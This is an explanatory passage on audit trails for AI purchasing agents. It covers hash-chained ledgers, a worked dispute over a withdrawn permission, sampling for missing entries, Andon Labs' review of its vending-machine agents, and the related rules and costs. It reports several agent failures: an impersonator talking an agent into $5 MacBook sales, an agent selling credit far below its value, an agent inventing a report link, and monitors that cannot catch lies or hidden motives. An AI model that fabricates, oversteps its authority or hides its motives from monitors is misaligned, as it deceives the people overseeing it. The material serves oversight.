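| Time | Offered on the 3rd at 10:14, accepted on the 4th at 09:30 | A permission may expire before the supplier accepts |
| Outside receipt | The supplier's acceptance, as saved by the mail server | The agent could invent an acceptance |
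| Later changes | On the 15th, the supplier sold the invoice to a finance company | The firm must pay the right party |
| Discharge | On the 30th, the bank confirmed a $12,000 payment to the finance company | It shows that the debt is closed, and on what evidence |

Software can fill in the times, versions and permission number from its own records, so the agent supplies only the terms. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that brokers may want to store the prompts and outputs of their AI systems and track which model version they used and when. For a purchasing agent, the version of the instructions matters as much as the model version, since a manager can change the agent's behaviour by editing one sentence.

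An audit trail should record the unique number of each account that messages an agent, because display names can be copied. At Andon Labs, the agents could see only the display names of people who wrote to them on Slack, a workplace chat service. Somebody set up a profile identical to an employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The order never went through because a human had to approve the final purchase. With only the display name on record, an auditor would have attributed the request to the employee.

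Nobody should be able to rewrite an entry, including the agent, so later changes go in as new lines. Software can also make tampering visible by computing a short code, called a hash, from each entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody changes entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored with entry 41. A person who controls the whole file could recompute every later hash, so the firm should send the latest hash each day to an outsider, such as its accountants. Comparing the hashes shows only whether anybody has altered the entries since then, not whether an entry was true when the software saved it.

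### Who allowed the compressor?

Suppose a supplier bills the firm $9,000 for a compressor. The workshop manager refuses to pay, saying that the permission to buy it had been withdrawn before the agent placed the order. An auditor looks up the order number and finds these records, all from May 20:

| Time | Event | Where the firm recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The manager allows the agent to spend up to $10,000 on a compressor by May 31 | Permission system |
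| 14:02:10 | The budget service checks the permission and reserves $9,000 | Budget service |
| 14:02:30 | The offer to buy goes to the supplier | Mail server |
| 14:02:50 | The manager withdraws the permission | Permission system |
| 14:20:00 | The supplier accepts | Mail server |

The manager is right about the sequence. The agent sent the offer at 14:03:30, 40 seconds after the manager withdrew the permission. The recorded times put the offer 20 seconds before the withdrawal, but the auditor checks the clock log and finds that the mail server ran exactly a minute slow that day and the other two clocks were right.

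The agent had permission when the budget service reserved the money. The software that sent the offer was at fault because it relied on that earlier check instead of checking the permission again just before sending. The trail also shows that the offer stayed open for more than 17 minutes before the supplier accepted it, so somebody could still have withdrawn it. The firm can prevent a repeat by having each cancelled permission trigger a search for open offers that depend on it.

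The auditor still has to check whether the manager had the authority to give the permission. That means finding the finance director's decision to let the manager approve purchases of up to, say, $20,000, and tracing the authority back to a person who had the power to commit the firm's money.

The firm may still have to pay the bill, because the supplier accepted an offer from the firm's usual address and had no way of knowing about the withdrawal. If the auditor had asked the agent, the agent could truthfully have said that the manager approved the purchase, and the firm would not have learned about the gap in its software.

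### Sampling from both ends

An auditor can trace one disputed order this closely, but not 5,000 undisputed ones. Auditors sample those instead, and what they can find depends on where they draw the sample from.

If reviewers start with the ledger, they pick entries and look for the evidence behind each one. This finds invented orders, wrong amounts and payments without a receipt. Even checking every entry would miss the unrecorded bracket order, because the ledger has no line for it.

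To find missing entries, auditors have to start with the evidence. They pick messages from the mail server, deliveries from the warehouse or lines from the bank statement, and check that the ledger contains each commitment they find. If a fraction f of promises is missing from the ledger, a random sample of n promises will include at least one missing promise with a probability of about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

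Suppose the agent failed to record 2% of its promises. A random sample of 50 promises has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Finding no omissions in a sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence that the ledger is complete.

If one message in ten contains a promise, a reviewer has to read about 1,500 messages to find 150 promises. A model can pick out the messages likely to contain one, but the reviewer should also read some that it passed over, since the model may miss the same kind of vague wording that the agent did. Auditors usually look at the largest items separately, because a random sample could easily miss a single $50,000 order.

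The auditor should choose the sample after the period has ended, without help from the agent or the team that runs it. The evidence must also come from every channel the agent can use. If the agent can make unrecorded phone calls, the auditor may find no trace of its spoken promises. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has a similar gap because it covers shares and listed options but not swaps. It would show a bank buying ViacomCBS shares, but not the swap with Archegos that led the bank to buy them.

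An entry can match its evidence even if the agent shouldn't have made the commitment. One of Andon Labs' agents agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. In a ledger entry for that sale, an auditor would object only to the field for the authority relied on, because nobody had told the agent that it could sell credit at 2% of its value. The chat messages would support every other line.

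### Reviewing Andon Labs' vending machines

Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies when it published its review in August 2025. More than 500 people had used them, and sales had passed $14,000. The company could still read almost every conversation with customers, but not all the tool calls, reasoning and messages between agents. It had other models do some of the reading.

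One group of models watched the agents in real time and reported clear cases of harm or misconduct. To save money, each model saw only short, overlapping runs of recent messages. Andon Labs admits that these models often could not tell whether an agent was telling the truth. If an agent learns a price in message 20 and misstates it in message 900, a model that reads 50 messages at a time never sees both at once, because the overlap helps only when the messages are close together.

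The company therefore also exported the agents' history from time to time and had a reasoning model read it in much larger pieces. The model can catch a false statement if the true one is in the same piece, but some facts are not in the history. When an employee asked for the latest monthly safety inspection, an agent using the small open model gpt-oss-20b gave a summary and a link to the full report. The report did not exist, and the agent had made up the link. Its reasoning showed this, but a reviewer without the reasoning would have had to open the link or ask for the inspector's copy.

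Andon Labs saved such reasoning where it could. It asked the agents to reflect daily on their goals, and read notes that it had told them were private. These records can help distinguish a lie from a mistake, but the company expects that more capable models could work out which of their words people read, and hide their motives. An auditor who finds no bad motive in the notes should not take that as proof that the order was honest.

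The review is useful mainly for its examples. Andon Labs was checking its own agents, and the report doesn't estimate how much misconduct the checks missed. The agents ran on models that are now over a year old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. Andon Labs could apply a stricter test for lying in its later reviews of simulated shops, because there it could know every supplier's real price. In a live business, the reviewer has to get such facts from outside.

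### What the rules say in late 2026

US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, so it would probably not cover a budget service either. It sets no enforceable standards for the models it does cover. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. For now, the guidance does not specify what the records of a bank's agents should contain, though other banking laws still apply to what the agents do.

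FINRA tells brokers that its rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It warns in its report that long chains of reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace, and it advises firms to consider how they will track what agents do and decide. Firms could follow this advice in many ways. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on FINRA's website, Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the kinds firms are beginning to explore, and adds that the post creates no new requirements.

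The European Union has gone furthest, because its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but this requirement is not yet in force. An amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026.

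Those dates will not matter to most purchasing agents, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and judging whether people can repay a loan, but not ordering valves. A log of events also may not be an audit trail of commitments, since a system could record every run and every error without recording what it promised a supplier.

The rules for the CAT may change too. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to run the database in place of the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it. Brokers would continue to report much the same data, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The proposal would keep the 50-millisecond standard and require firms to hold clock logs for at least three years, whereas FINRA's rule requires five. The public has until January 25, 2027 to comment (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of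 Trade Data*, 2026).

### The cost of keeping everything

The dispute over the CAT is largely about money. In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, although savings later brought it down to $188 million. Costs exceeded the estimate mainly because of volume. The original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Cloud fees that year came to $135 million, or about 88 cents per million events.

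An agent's records can also grow faster than its work, because each call to the model repeats the earlier history. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, each adding 500 words, and never compacts its history. Saving every call in full would store about 250 million words, while saving only the new text would store 500,000 and still let software rebuild any call. If the agent does compact its history, the firm also has to save each summary, because an auditor may need to see what text the agent was given when it forgot the cancellation fee.

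Privacy is a stronger objection than storage. A full record of an agent's work puts customers' complaints, employees' messages and perhaps passwords in one place. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In January 2026 the SEC approved removing customers' names, addresses and dates of birth from it. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they must ask the brokers for the customer's name.

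A firm can do the same by putting a customer number in the ledger and keeping the names elsewhere. This slows investigations, and the names remain in the original emails, which an auditor needs to check what the agent promised. The firm can limit who may open those emails, log each access, and delete them once no one can bring a claim over the deal.

Many records also go unread. Until recently, the CAT linked each day's orders twice, producing a provisional version the day after the trade and a final version later. The exchanges told the SEC that they used only the final version. Ending the daily provisional run should save $2–3 million a year. Regulators can still order a provisional run when they need one, for an estimated $8,000–12,000, and this is cheaper than running it daily unless they order more than about 170 a year.

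The same approach suits an agent's records. The firm keeps the commitment entries and their receipts for as long as anyone could dispute them. It keeps the bulky logs of reasoning and tool calls for a shorter time and pieces them together only when a question comes up. As a result, it will sometimes delete a log that would have explained an old mistake. To check that the records it keeps are usable, the firm can have someone outside the team that runs the agent pick an old order at random every few months and try to find the permission for it.
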